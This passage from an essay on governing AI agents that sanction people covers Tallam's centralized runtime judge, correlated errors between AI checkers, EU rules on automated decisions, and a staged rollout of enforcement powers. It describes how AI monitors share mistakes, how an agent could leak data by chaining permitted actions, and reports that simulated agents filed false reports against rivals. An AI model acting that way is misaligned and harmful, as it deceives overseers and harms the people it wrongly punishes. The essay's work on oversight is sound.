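*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates judging from enforcing but deliberately puts all the judging in one place. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an agent may take each action. Four other planes, which cover networks, identities, devices and data, enforce its decisions with existing tools such as firewalls and login systems.

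Tallam argues for a single judge because several judges would each see only part of what an agent is doing. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file, write summaries and send e-mail, yet leak the file by doing all three in a row. Only a judge that sees the whole plan can catch this.

Besides allowing or refusing an action, the judge can pause it, send it to a person, or undo it afterwards. An agent can't delegate more authority than it has, so one that may only suspend accounts can't create a helper that deletes them. If an essential plane can't carry out its part, the action doesn't go ahead. That is a sensible default for sanctions, although an outage could also prevent an agent from restoring an account.

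When judgment is concentrated in the reasoning plane, all four enforcers apply any bad rule it uses, and none reconsiders whether the penalty is deserved. AgentCity's human panel might catch such a rule but could be far too slow to stop a leak. An organization could combine the two approaches by letting Tallam's judge block an agent's own actions immediately while an outside person decides on penalties for other people.

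In Tallam's tests, which didn't use working agents, the central software kept delegated authority within its limits in every trial and took less than ten millionths of a second per decision. Separate judgment therefore doesn't have to be slow when software does it, since the delay comes from involving people.

All these designs leave open who has the right to set the basic rules. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written by an agent's own operator can limit what the agent can reach but can't settle the legal authority under which it acts. They propose an independent registry that ties every agent to a legally responsible person, software that checks each action against current law, and a way to revoke an agent's authority. This would put part of the rule-making outside the operator's control, but they still list empirical validation as an open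 question.

### Why a second model adds less than it seems to

Companies often have one AI model check another because it is much cheaper than hiring a person. Suppose two models review sanctions that should be refused, and each approves 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both models approve only 10% × 10% = 1% of these sanctions. But their errors may not be independent, because if one model misjudges an unusual invoice, the other may well misjudge it too.

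Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With two error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

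| Correlation between errors | Wrongful sanctions that both models approve | Share of the first model's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The middle rows are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal states. With one method, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With another method, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.35.

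Switching to a different family therefore helps only a little. In the example, it would cut the joint error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Staying in the same family but choosing a second model with a 5% error rate would cut it to 2.9%. In the actual tests, pairs from different families accepted the same false statement slightly less often by one method and slightly more often by the other.

Buying the deciding and enforcing systems from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For one pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99%,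 although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as checks on one another. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and general language models tended to make mistakes in the same places.

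Giving the second checker different evidence probably helps more. If the first model checks prices, the second could check the seller's explanation and invoices without seeing the first model's verdict. The operator can then run both on old cases with known answers and count how often they fail together, instead of multiplying their error rates, which assumes that their failures are independent.

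### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

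Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so operators may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European courts have made it harder to avoid the rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so splitting the work between two companies doesn't avoid Article 22. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court heard a case about drivers whom Uber had cut off for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

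The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee its automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These overseers can still be the platform's own employees, so the directive does not require an independent appeal.

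The rule has no general exception for short emergency suspensions, so platforms lose some of the speed that makes automatic freezes attractive. A platform that wants to stop fraud at night needs staff on duty. The rule also wouldn't help the kettle seller, because she sells goods through the marketplace rather than her labor.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, but only four of the 27 did so, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Haász's report on the missed deadline (2026) also lists Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating bills. A directive generally binds private companies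 only through national law, so most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps can't yet rely on the new rule.

### Whether human reviewers really review

Lawmakers who require a human decision assume that the human will think about it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

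Reviewers with more time may also defer to the software. Polish job centers once used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. The program may usually have been right, so that figure alone doesn't prove the clerks were careless.

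Better evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a program to show staff some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They may have noticed the errors because they had other information about the families. The lower reversal rate for Michigan's investigated cases suggests the same, though less clearly.

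Human review therefore seems to work when reviewers have time, their own evidence and permission to disagree. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary is likely to share its mistakes, so the calculation for two similar models also applies to her.

An operator can test whether reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If a reviewer approves 40 of 50 planted cases that she should have rejected, her approval is little evidence that a proposal is correct, however long she spends on each one. Her overall rate of agreement with the software wouldn't reveal this, because if 95% of its proposals are correct, someone who approves everything is right 95% of the time.

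### Giving an agent an enforcement lever

An organization that is about to let an agent punish people should start with the levers that do the least damage when the agent is wrong. It could add them in this order:

| Step | What the agent may do | Who has to approve each use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report a suspected violation to staff | Nobody, because staff decide what happens next |
| 2 | Warn the person and name the rule | Nobody |
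| 3 | Hold one payment or hide one listing for up to a day | Nobody beforehand, but the hold expires unless a person renews it |
| 4 | Suspend an account, withhold money for longer or report someone to the authorities | A trained employee whose pay and targets don't depend on the outcome |
| 5 | Prepare a permanent closure or confiscation | Someone outside the organization who can refuse |

Local law may require approval sooner. In a country that has adopted the Platform Work Directive, a person would have to decide on even a one-day suspension of a courier. An agent that competes with the people it could punish shouldn't get past the first step, because agents in simulations filed false reports to get rid of rivals.

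Before each new step, someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work should re-examine a random sample of its past actions, including those nobody contested. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate is very probably below 1%. A manager whose sales or savings the agent improves shouldn't approve the next step.

This evidence may not apply to a new version of the model. Caputo proposes that the law treat a large enough change to a government agency's AI system as an amendment to the rule the system applies. A company could apply the same principle by returning the agent to an earlier step until it passes a new review.

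At every step, the agent should be unable to change the rule or its thresholds, edit the record of its actions, or decide appeals. The person it punishes should be told which rule, facts and threshold were involved, as the German authority ordered Amazon to tell its sellers.

The organization also needs to be able to take back the power it has given the agent. It could test this by switching the agent off for a day every few months and having staff do the work by hand. If they can't manage without serious disruption, the organization should train or hire people who can before giving the agent more power.
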